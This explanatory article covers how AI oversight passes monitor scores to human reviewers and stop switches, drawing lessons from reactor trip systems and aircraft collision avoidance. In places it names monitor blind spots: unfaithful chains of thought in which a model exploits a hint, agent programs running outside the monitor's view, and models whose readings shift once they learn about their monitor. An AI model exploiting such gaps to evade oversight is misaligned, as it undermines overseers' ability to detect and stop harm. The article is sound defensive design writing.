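# How AI oversight systems pass readings from monitoring to enforcement

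## What are the parts of an oversight system, and what passes between them?

An AI oversight system is the software, equipment and people that watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Organisations often assign watching and stepping in to separate components or teams. For example, one program scores the AI's behaviour, a rule turns high scores into alerts, a person reads the alerts, and another program shuts the AI down. Even when the score is right, harm can follow if nobody receives the alert, someone misreads it, or it reaches the right person an hour late. Nuclear plants and aircraft divide the work in a similar way and have done so for much longer.

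### The four jobs

The AI governance paper *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four steps, in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide on an intervention and then intervene. These steps correspond to the jobs of measuring, interpreting, deciding and acting.

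A monitor observes behaviour and produces a reading, which is a value, score, label or flag about something observed at a given time. Interpretation means judging what the reading means and whether it requires action. Deciding means choosing the action and ordering it. Enforcement carries out the order and changes what the watched system can do, for example by blocking an action, pausing a run or shutting the system down. A hand-over is the passing of a reading or decision, with any accompanying information, from one component to the next.

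One component can do several or all of these jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who notices a wrong output from a diagnostic AI, judges it a risk to the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that filters its chatbot's replies for unsafe text before sending them. A single program can score a reply, compare the score with a limit and withhold the reply, so little is likely to be lost between steps. Splitting the jobs has advantages, since a person can weigh circumstances that a score leaves out, and a separate switch may still work when the monitor has crashed. But each split adds a hand-over where information can be lost.

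### A coding agent, its monitor and its reviewer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The language model inside such an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a program that runs commands) and the inputs for it. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result. Before the tool runs, other software can inspect the call and, if necessary, refuse it.

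Monitors for AI systems differ in what they observe. Casper and colleagues list inputs, outputs, internal processing and chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Many monitors are classifiers, models that sort material into categories such as safe and unsafe, usually by assigning it a numerical score.

For example, a company's programmers might use a coding agent. A monitor reads the agent's tool calls and chain of thought and keeps a running score for each session, from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 100. When the score reaches 80, a rule sends an alert to an on-call reviewer. The reviewer is an engineer who can open the session record and use a stop switch to end the session and cancel the agent's access to company systems.

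A programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. At 14:02 the agent opens a file containing the passwords to the customer database, and the score jumps from 15 to 86. The rule compares 86 with 80 and sends a message to the reviewer's phone. The reviewer opens it at 14:09, sees that the test has nothing to do with customer data, and presses the stop switch. In this sequence, the monitor passes a number to the rule, the rule passes a message to the reviewer, and the reviewer passes a command to the switch.

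Other fields use different names for these parts and divide the work differently. In refineries and chemical plants, engineers speak of a sensor, a logic solver and a final element, often a valve. The nuclear standard IEEE 603 has only two groups, and access control in computing, which governs who may use which file or service, also mainly uses two parts.

| Job | Coding agent | Process industry | Nuclear plants | Access control in computing |
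|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Monitor | Sensor | Sense-and-command features | Outside the pair |
| Interpret | Alert rule, then reviewer | Logic solver | Sense-and-command features | Decision point |
| Decide | Reviewer | Logic solver | Sense-and-command features | Decision point |
| Act | Stop switch | Final element | Execute features | Enforcement point |

The match is rough. A logic solver interprets a pressure reading and decides how to respond in one step, by comparing the reading with a limit, but the coding agent's alert rule only determines whether a person should look.

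### What a reading has to contain

To act on a reading of 86, the reviewer also needs to know what the monitor measured, when, on what scale and with what confidence. The reviewer must also know whether the monitor was working and what it did not cover.

The monitor's session score might be the average over all tool calls or the highest score of any single call. If a session has 200 calls, of which 199 score 10 and one scores 99, the average is about 10.4 and the maximum is 99. Both are correct session scores, but only the maximum sets off the alert. The scale can also be unclear. A score of 86 could be an estimated 86% probability of harm, a measure of how bad the harm would be, or only a sign that the session looks worse than one that scored 70.

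Time covers two moments, when the behaviour happened and when the monitor scored it. If the monitor works through a queue and runs 20 minutes behind, a score that arrives at 14:22 describes behaviour from 14:02, and the agent has since moved on to something else. Gaube and colleagues point out more generally that the delay between a warning sign and the failure it points to limits what an overseer can still do. Confidence matters most when the score is near the threshold. If the threshold is 80, a score of 86 give or take 3 is clearly above it, but a score of 86 give or take 25 could come from an ordinary session.

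A reading can easily leave out whether the monitor was working, because a broken monitor and a quiet session can look the same. If the monitor crashes at 13:40 and the reviewer's screen keeps showing the last score, 15, the reviewer sees a reassuring score all afternoon. A common remedy is to have the monitor send a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running, and to use a separate code for "no score" so that nobody mistakes a blank for a zero.

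Finally, a score covers only what the monitor reads. The coding agent's monitor reads tool calls and reasoning text, so a low score is not evidence about a program that the agent started earlier and that now runs by itself. The reasoning text may also be incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. For example, models have presented a logical argument when they had exploited a hint, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

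A complete reading does not guarantee a correct judgement. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The items above mostly make information available. They also help the overseer interpret it, but a reviewer with forty open alerts may never read them.

### Checks before an action and reviews after it

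How much the reviewer's seven minutes matter depends on what the agent's action had already done by then. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, classifies a review by whether it happens before or after an output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If a company holds back a day's decisions until an evening review, the review counts as a check beforehand. A review of yesterday's logs comes afterwards, since it can only change what the system does in future. An intervention one second after a payment has gone through also counts as a review afterwards.

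In the example, the agent had already read the passwords when the score jumped, so the reviewer was too late to stop that tool call, and the company will have to change the passwords. The reviewer can still use the stop switch to prevent later calls in the same session, such as one that copies the customer database, provided the agent has not made them within the seven minutes. Baum and Laux make a similar observation about a self-driving car. A person may have to confirm each lane change and may be able to override the choice of route, but emergency braking happens too fast for either, and the person can influence it only by adjusting its settings in advance. Similarly, whoever set the coding agent's alert threshold at 80 influenced every later session without watching any of them.

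Baum and Laux also distinguish a human "gate", whose input the system needs before it can proceed, from a human "switch", who can stop or redirect a system that proceeds by default. The on-call reviewer is a switch. If the company changed its software so that a score of 80 froze the agent until the reviewer approved its next step, the reviewer would become a gate for those sessions. The agent would then wait if the reviewer was asleep, instead of carrying on.

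### Errors, defaults and layers

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does when an answer doesn't arrive. A fail-safe default is the action a system takes when a reading, a decision or power is missing, chosen to put the system in a safe state. For instance, the coding agent's software could freeze the agent whenever no score has arrived for ten seconds. But which state is safe depends on what the agent is doing. Freezing it while it writes a draft does no damage, but freezing it halfway through moving a database may leave incomplete data in both the old and new locations.

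An oversight system will make errors even when every component is running. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A miss occurs when harmful behaviour raises no alarm, and a false alarm occurs when harmless behaviour raises one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 sessions in 1,000 are harmful. With the threshold at 80, the rule catches 7 of them and flags 20 harmless sessions. At 60, it catches 9 and flags 90 harmless ones. The monitor is no better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, so catching two more harmful sessions gives the reviewer 70 more false alarms.

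A false alarm wastes a few minutes if the reviewer dismisses it, but if it leads to enforcement, it becomes a spurious trip, which is a shutdown or block when nothing was wrong. Fail-safe defaults also cause spurious trips, since a crashed monitor would freeze every agent in the company. A company that finds these trips too disruptive may be tempted to switch the defaults off.

The system can also fail to stop harm after the monitor has detected it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) suggests multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates as a simple measure when nothing better exists. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of harmful sessions, detects 80% of those it covers, and the reviewer stops half of the detected ones in time. The system then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the harm, counting each session equally, although someone looking only at the monitor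 would report 80%. The multiplication works only if each rate refers to the cases that passed the step before. The formula has no separate factor for the hand-over, so an alert lost on its way to the reviewer lowers the remediation rate just as a slow reviewer would, and the two can't be told apart from the figures.

Any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so designers use defence in depth, which means arranging several layers of protection so that one layer's failure does not by itself cause harm. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that AI developers are adopting this strategy by combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment. The layers add more protection if they fail independently. If two monitors each miss 1 harmful session in 10, both will miss the same session 1 time in 100 if their misses are independent,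 but 1 time in 10 if they always miss the same sessions. The extreme case is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. For example, if the monitor and the stop switch both depended on the company's login service, one outage would disable both.

Gaube and colleagues use "layer" for groups of people who oversee the same system with different powers. Their real-time layer corrects single outputs, their systemic layer retrains or redesigns the AI based on patterns across many cases, and their compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. One group may have to escalate a reading, which means sending it to a person or team with more authority to act. For example, if the on-call reviewer finds that the agent opens password files every week, stopping one session will not solve the problem, so the reviewer has to send the finding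 to a team that can change the agent.

### Oversight and control

Researchers do not agree on which of these activities to call oversight and which to call control. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words, found the usage muddled in both fields, and proposed a distinction. They use "control" for operational activity before or while the system runs, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for activity after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often serves to detect them, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. One of their examples of oversight is anomaly detection, in which software alerts a person to something unusual and the person can then use a control to intervene.

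Other recent work draws the boundary between control and oversight differently. Casper and colleagues say that control often works through feedback loops of monitoring and intervention, which makes the monitor part of control. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Gaube and colleagues place both monitoring and intervention within human oversight. Whether the coding agent's chain, from the score to the stop switch, counts as control or oversight therefore depends on the definition, and under Manheim and Homewood's it includes both.

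Much of this is a dispute about words, but Manheim and Homewood are right that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control, whichever terms we use. If the coding agent's alerts went only to someone who could neither stop the agent nor quickly reach someone who could, they would accurately record the damage but not prevent it. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that a human overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do so.

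Manheim and Homewood also concede that the boundary they draw can move. A factory with automated machines and a human quality inspector can be described as two systems, a production line and an inspector who oversees it, or as one system that includes the inspector. They consider the choice a management decision that affects how the factory runs. For the coding agent, a two-system description could put the monitor under a safety team and the stop switch under the engineers who run the servers. Someone would then have to be responsible for the message from the monitor to the switch, and neither team's part of the description would include it.

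## How does a nuclear reactor turn a reading into a shutdown?

In a nuclear plant, the reactor protection system handles every step from the sensor to the switch. It measures quantities such as pressure, temperature and the rate of the nuclear reaction, and it shuts the reactor down when one of them reaches a limit. Engineers call this shutdown a reactor trip, or scram. A reactor's heat comes from a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so the chain reaction stops when the rods drop into the core.

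The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* is a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. It describes the protection system in reactors designed by Westinghouse. In the older of two common versions of this system, the logic consists of relays, which are switches operated by an electric current.

### From the sensor to the rods

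The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Four sensors measure the pressure there, each in its own protection channel. Each sensor sends its signal to a bistable, an electronic switch that compares it with a setpoint of 2,385 pounds per square inch. The bistable's output carries a voltage while the pressure is below the setpoint and drops to zero when the pressure reaches or exceeds it.

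The output powers one relay in each of two logic cabinets, called train A and train B. When a relay loses power, it opens a contact in its cabinet. Current flows through the cabinet until any two of the four channels' contacts are open.

That current feeds an undervoltage coil, which holds a reactor trip breaker closed. When the current stops, the breaker opens. Each train has its own breaker, and the two are wired in series on the line that powers the rod drives. Opening either one cuts power to all the drives, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

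Most of the information in the reading is lost on the way to the breaker. The bistable only compares the pressure with a set limit, so its output is the same for 2,386 as for 2,900 and doesn't show whether the pressure was rising or falling. The breaker can work without this information because engineers did the difficult work of interpreting the pressure years in advance, before the plant started. The plant's owner sets the operating limits in a safety analysis, and the NRC attaches them to the operating licence.

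Operators need more information than the breaker receives, so the plant sends it to them by a separate route. In the newer, solid-state version, about 200 status lamps and 100 alarm displays show the state of the logic. A flashing lamp means that trains A and B are in different states, which warns operators of a fault in the protection system itself.

### Two out of four

A faulty pressure sensor can read normal when the pressure is high, or high when it is normal. If one high reading were enough to trip the reactor, every false high reading would shut it down unnecessarily. If all four sensors had to read high, one false normal reading could prevent a necessary shutdown. Requiring two high readings out of four tolerates one fault of either kind.

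| State of the four channels | What it takes to trip the reactor |
|---|---|
| All working | Any 2 of 4 |
| One stuck at "normal" | 2 of the other 3 |
| One stuck at "trip" | 1 of the other 3 |
| One stuck at "normal", one at "trip" | 1 of the other 2 |

The arrangement also lets technicians test one channel while the reactor runs. They put that channel in the tripped state, and any one of the other three can then shut the reactor down. Some neutron detectors have only two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, so testing one this way would cause a shutdown. Technicians have to bypass the channel they are testing instead, which leaves only one channel able to trip the reactor.

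Unlike the sensors, which vote, either of the two trains can trip the reactor on its own. The designers guarded against both false and missed trips among the sensors, but after the vote they favoured shutting down. If a faulty breaker opens by itself, the owner loses some electricity, but if one stays closed, the reactor still shuts down as long as the other opens.

### Why a loss of power leads to shutdown

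Each step from the bistable to the rod drives needs electricity to keep the reactor running, so losing power at any step moves the reactor closer to shutdown. A cut wire between a bistable and a relay has the same effect as a high pressure reading in that channel. If an undervoltage coil loses power, its breaker opens. According to the NRC's manual, loss of input power is the most likely way for the protection system to fail, so the designers made that failure lead to the safe state.

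This fail-safe default covers only failures that remove power. The NRC (1985) warned plants about short circuits in the cards that feed the undervoltage coils in the solid-state version. A short circuit can keep a coil powered after the logic has signaled a trip. One failed card leaves the automatic trip without redundancy, and two disable it. The NRC later reported in a supplement that problems with these cards were continuing.

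The default of removing power doesn't suit everything the protection system does, either. The system also starts the engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling pumps, and its logic has to switch relays on to do so. A pump needs electricity to run, so removing power can't be the command that starts it.

### Why a protective action must run to completion

An improving reading may only mean that the protective action has begun to work. Suppose pressure rises above the setpoint, the rods begin to fall, and the pressure drops back below the setpoint a moment later. If the trip signal then disappeared and the drives caught the rods halfway, the reactor would be in a state nobody had planned for. A signal hovering around the setpoint could also start and stop the same pump repeatedly.

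IEEE 603, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for nuclear safety systems, therefore has a clause on "completion of protective action" (IEEE, 2009). It requires that a protective action, once started, continue to the end of its intended sequence, and that an operator act deliberately to return the system to normal. In the reactor trip, the breakers help enforce this rule mechanically, because an open breaker stays open until someone closes it, even if the pressure recovers.

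### What IEEE 603 separates

IEEE 603 divides a safety system into sense-and-command features, execute features and power sources, according to IEEE's abstract of the standard. Sense-and-command features include the sensors, bistables and logic. Execute features carry out the command, and for a reactor trip these are the breakers and the rods. Power sources are a separate category because both groups depend on them, and the failure of a shared supply could disable both at once.

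In an older standard, IEEE 279, the protection system runs "from sensors to actuation device input terminals", according to IEEE, so it ends where the command enters the breaker. IEEE 603 covers a wider range of equipment under the name "safety system", which includes the protection system.

The standard's independence rules are meant to stop one fault from spreading. In the Westinghouse design, each channel has its own sensor, cable route, equipment rack and power source. When technicians test a trip breaker, they close a bypass breaker beside it to keep the rods powered. If someone tries to close the second bypass breaker too, both bypass breakers open, so nobody can bypass both trains at once.

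The plant's ordinary control system also needs pressure readings, and buying separate sensors for every purpose would be expensive. Designers therefore let some control equipment use a protection channel's signal, but only through an isolation amplifier. This device sends out a copy of the signal, which never returns to the protection racks, and keeps faults on the control side from travelling back.

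Isolation stops electrical faults, but the control system can still act on a wrong reading. Suppose it uses the first channel's pressure sensor, which sticks at a low value. The control system turns on heaters to raise the pressure, and the real pressure climbs towards the setpoint while the first channel still reads low. One fault has created the danger and disabled one of the channels that should detect it. The NRC's manual requires the protection system to still work if a second, independent failure occurs. With four channels, two would remain after that failure, which is enough to trip the reactor. With three channels and a two-out-of-three vote, only one would remain, so sharing the sensor in this case requires a fourth channel.

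A correction sheet from IEEE (1995) presents the same reasoning as a flowchart. The designer imagines a credible event and asks whether it makes a non-safety system act, whether that action creates a need for protection, and whether the event also blocks the channels that should respond. If all three answers are yes, the designer has to provide other channels or equipment that the event does not affect.

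### Which edition applies

The current edition of IEEE 603 is from 2018, but American law still refers to the 1991 edition with its 1995 correction sheet. The NRC's proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), sets out which plants must follow which document. Applications since 13 May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition. Plants with construction permits issued between 1971 and that date may follow either IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition, and plants with earlier permits may keep to their original licence terms.

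The proposal would adopt the 2018 edition of the standard. Public comments closed in February 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker last updated on 1 September, lists 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule. The engineers who maintain the standard already plan another revision, which IEEE PES's *Application of IEEE 603 Safety System Criteria to Advanced Reactors* says will also cover reactors not cooled by ordinary water and endorse methods that weigh risks by their probability.

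### The trip system among the IAEA's five levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes defence in depth as five levels, each of which deals with problems that the previous level failed to stop.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, good maintenance |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control systems that correct a drifting pressure |
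| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency core cooling |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their effects | Protecting the containment building after core damage |
| 5 | Reduce harm from radioactive releases | Evacuation and sheltering |

The trip system belongs at the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Shutting down the reactor after a minor upset prevents an accident from developing. If an accident has already begun, the same breakers open and the protection system also starts emergency cooling. Engineers have put the trip system at either level, depending on which function they had in mind.

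A sensor used for both control and protection connects two levels, so the rules for shared sensors also protect the levels' independence. Because many accident plans assume that the reactor has shut down, engineers separately consider cases in which the trip fails. They call this an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), a foreseeable upset in which the rods do not drop.

### Salem 1, February 1983

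On 25 February 1983 the protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. According to the NRC's report, this event led people to realise that the automatic trip had also failed on 22 February. Operators had pressed the manual trip that day at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the rods fell and the reactor shut down as expected, which hid the failure.

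The sensors, the voting and both logic trains had worked correctly, but at the last step the undervoltage devices attached to the breakers stuck instead of releasing. The two breakers were of the same type and had been maintained the same way, so having two gave little protection against this common-cause failure.

The manual trip succeeded because it used a second coil in the same breakers. Each breaker has an undervoltage coil, which opens the breaker when it loses power, and a shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker when it receives power. At Salem the automatic signal reached only the undervoltage coil, while the operators' switch worked both. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the later arrangement, in which the automatic signal also works both. Because the coils respond to opposite changes in power, a fault that defeats one is less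 likely to defeat the other.

In both February events at Salem, the correct command reached the breakers, so a test that ended at their input terminals would have found nothing wrong. IEEE 279 placed the boundary of the protection system at those terminals, although its definition of a protective function extended to the completion of the action.

The NRC treated the failure as a wider problem than maintenance at one plant. In July 1983 it wrote to all reactor licensees, and the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) covered management as well as the reliability of trip systems. Trouble had also appeared in a newer Westinghouse breaker at the McGuire plant and in a General Electric breaker at San Onofre, according to an NRC account of the follow-up, so replacing Salem's breakers with another model would not have been enough. A separate review, which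 the NRC summarises in its list of generic issues, examined whether better event reports and trend analysis could have predicted the failure.

### Why regulators ask for a diverse backup

More copies of the same breaker would not have helped much at Salem. Regulators therefore ask for diversity, a second way to reach the safety goal that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The NRC distinguishes diversity in what the sensors measure from diversity in how the breakers open. Loss of cooling may affect a reactor's temperature, pressure and water level, so the reactor can still trip even if one of these measurements doesn't reveal the problem.

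A backup can also respond when the trip itself fails. The staff paper behind the NRC's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* proposed design changes to improve shutdown or limit the damage when a reactor fails to shut down. In Westinghouse plants, the resulting backup starts an emergency supply of water to the steam generators and stops the turbine. It does not need the trip breakers to open, so it can reduce the danger even when they stick.

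Figures in the NRC's manual help explain the concern. Failures of the protection system account for 6.3% of the calculated risk of core damage at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. If the system never worked, the calculated risk would rise by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah. The system contributes little to the risk because it is very reliable, but the large increases show how much the rest of the plant's protection depends on it.

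The NRC took years to adopt the backup rule. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, describes regulators and industry exchanging studies throughout the 1970s. The NRC adopted the rule in June 1984, after a shutdown failure in 1980 and the two at Salem. The group argues that other measures had already reduced the hazard by then. This criticism concerns the rule's timing and how much it added, and does not weaken the case for diversity.

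The NRC now accepts defenses against common-cause failure other than diversity. The 2018 edition of IEEE 603 contains a clause on such failures that the 1991 edition lacks, and the NRC proposes to make only its first sentence binding. That sentence requires designers to address common causes that could defeat the safety function. In digital systems, where several channels may run the same faulty software, a designer may justify the design with risk calculations and other preventive measures instead of adding a different system. This gives designers more freedom, but safety depends more on whether their analysis has found the shared weakness.

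### Three Mile Island, March 1979

The trip worked at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let steam out. Within about ten seconds of the pumps stopping, the protection system had dropped the control rods.

The pressure then fell, and the control system cut the power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that held the relief valve open. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A control panel light that showed whether the solenoid had power went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours while cooling water escaped.

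The light correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's position. A sensor on the valve stem would have shown the position directly. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which was indirect evidence that the valve was open. But the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high temperatures there, so they assumed the heat was harmless.

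Emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into the reactor. The operators cut back the flow because the water level in the pressurizer was high and they believed the system might overfill. The core was losing water, and about half of the core eventually melted. A rule that protective actions must be completed keeps a brief improvement in a signal from cancelling them, but it gives much less protection against operators who have the authority to intervene and misunderstand the state of the plant.

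The NRC afterwards required plants to install a direct indication of whether relief valves are open. At Salem, too, operators lacked information about what happened after the command, although there the breakers stayed closed and the manual trip worked. In both cases, the people relying on the equipment needed a reading back from it that showed whether it had carried out the command.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

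The screen for stopping the coding agent in the earlier example could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the light at Three Mile Island. When the reviewer presses the stop switch, the screen might show "session stopped" as soon as the command leaves the reviewer's computer, even if the agent is still running. A better display would wait until the company's servers report that the agent's programs have ended and that the servers now reject its login credentials.

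The completion rule also suits AI oversight. A frozen agent makes no tool calls, so its suspicion score may fall soon after the freeze. If software released the agent whenever the score dropped below 80, a drop caused by the freeze could end the freeze, even though it wouldn't be evidence that the freeze was unnecessary. Requiring a deliberate decision to restart the agent avoids this.

A company can imitate the undervoltage coil by giving the agent credentials that expire after a minute unless the oversight system renews them. If the monitor or the network fails, the agent loses access without anyone sending a command. The drawback, as in the earlier database example, is that the agent may lose access halfway through a task.

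Setpoints transfer less easily to AI oversight. A reactor has a limited set of important variables, and engineers can use physics to calculate what damage a given pressure would cause, then choose a setpoint with a margin. The people who chose a suspicion score of 80 may have had good data from past sessions, but they had no equivalent safety analysis connecting the score to harm. The score's meaning depends on the monitor and the task, and it may change when the company updates the agent.

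Voting among four sensors that measure the same pressure helps because many faults, such as a broken wire, affect one sensor at a time. Four copies of one classifier would tend to misjudge the same unusual session, so a two-out-of-four vote among them would add little. Combining a monitor that reads tool calls with another that checks which files actually changed would be closer to the reactor's use of different variables.

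Reactor engineers also know what safe state they are trying to reach, so they can plan for it years ahead. The rods should be in, and the core needs cooling because it goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, as it did at Three Mile Island. For an AI agent, the company may have to define a different safe stopping point for each kind of work.

The water pressure in a reactor does not change because someone has installed a sensor or plans to act on its reading, although the sensor may break or give a wrong value. An AI model, however, can receive information about its monitor, and developers may train it in ways that change the monitor's readings. The nuclear methods for finding broken equipment are still useful for AI monitors, but they were developed for a plant whose variables do not adapt to the shutdown threshold.

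## How does aviation divide warning from action?

An aircraft in flight can't shut down as a reactor can, and a manoeuvre that avoids one danger may lead into another. Aircraft designers have therefore divided the work of warning and acting in several ways. The collision-avoidance system TCAS selects a manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, moves part of the tail automatically. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a backup before the aircraft reaches a limit.

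### How TCAS moves from tracking to a command

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last line of defence if they fail. An onboard computer sends radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft answer automatically. The computer uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction, altitude and closing speed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation (BFU), explains how TCAS turns this tracking into a command.

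Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft will be closest. Two jets 13 kilometres apart and closing at 1,300 kilometres an hour have 36 seconds. If one is slowly overtaking the other from the same distance, they have many minutes, so time is usually a better guide to urgency than distance.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before another aircraft's projected closest approach. A voice announces "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on a cockpit display. The crew should look for the aircraft and prepare to act, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

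If the conflict persists until about 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The vertical speed indicator shows the required rate in green and the rates to avoid in red. The pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS can later raise the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute, lower it or reverse the direction. It announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

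TCAS measures, interprets and decides, and the pilot only carries out the decision, because there is little time to act. If both pilots react in five seconds, 30 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest. At 1,500 feet per minute, each aircraft can climb or descend 750 feet in that time. Together they gain at most 1,500 feet of separation, and less in practice because neither reaches that rate immediately. Every second that a crew spends checking the resolution advisory with a controller reduces that separation. The traffic advisory gives the crew 13 seconds beforehand to understand the situation.

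### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet bound for Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

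| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Starts to descend as TCAS announces "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot complies | |
| 21:35:03 | Acknowledges the instruction to descend | | Repeats it |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
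| 21:35:19 | | Reports "TCAS descent" by radio | Does not notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collides with the Boeing | Collides with the Tupolev | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then added to the confusion by reporting traffic on the crew's right when the Boeing was on their left.

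The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. Even so, the BFU concluded that the controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If the Tupolev's crew had instead followed TCAS and climbed, the Boeing would have descended safely below them. Both solutions were workable, but the Tupolev followed the controller while the Boeing followed TCAS. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction.

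TCAS could in principle have reversed its advice and told the Boeing to climb. The version on both aircraft allowed a reversal only if, among other conditions, they were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two jets were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met this condition. Designers had restricted reversals because a system that repeatedly changed its advice would lose pilots' trust. A later FAA booklet describes version 7.1, which improves the reversal logic for aircraft that follow each other up or down. It also replaces the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the clearer "level off, level off".

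### Warnings that did not reach the controller

A ground-based conflict alert should have made TCAS unnecessary that night. But technicians in Zurich were working on the radar system and had put it into a reduced mode without the visual alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing on the screen showed the controller that the alert was unavailable, so he did not know. A second controller might have noticed the conflict without the alert, but he was resting. The company's managers had tolerated this night-time practice for years.

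Across the border in Karlsruhe, another controller's system did raise an alert at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. He tried to phone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the direct telephone lines and the backup had a fault. The lines came back at 21:34:37, but the Zurich controller was by then dealing with the two jets and an approaching Airbus, and nobody answered Karlsruhe's later calls. Karlsruhe had the correct reading for most of the time in which someone could easily have used it.

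An audible alarm also sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it. It sounded only once and did not require anyone to acknowledge it. The Boeing crew's radio report overlapped with a call from the Airbus on another frequency. BFU recommended that alarms continue until a controller acknowledges them, that screens show when the alert is unavailable, and that telephone systems reroute calls automatically. It also asked for a data link that sends resolution advisories straight to controllers, so that they would not rely on a busy crew to report them.

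### Which instruction comes first

The Tupolev's crew had received contradictory guidance about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but placed the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left the choice of action to their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions among the most important tools for avoiding collisions in one passage and prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory in another.

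Officials disagreed after the accident too. The German broadcaster DW reported that European officials believed international rules obliged pilots to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected their crews to consider both sources and decide. BFU had the better argument about how the system works. A pilot who weighs the two instructions may choose well for one aircraft, but TCAS has already given the other aircraft the opposite command, so the coordination works only if both crews follow the same source.

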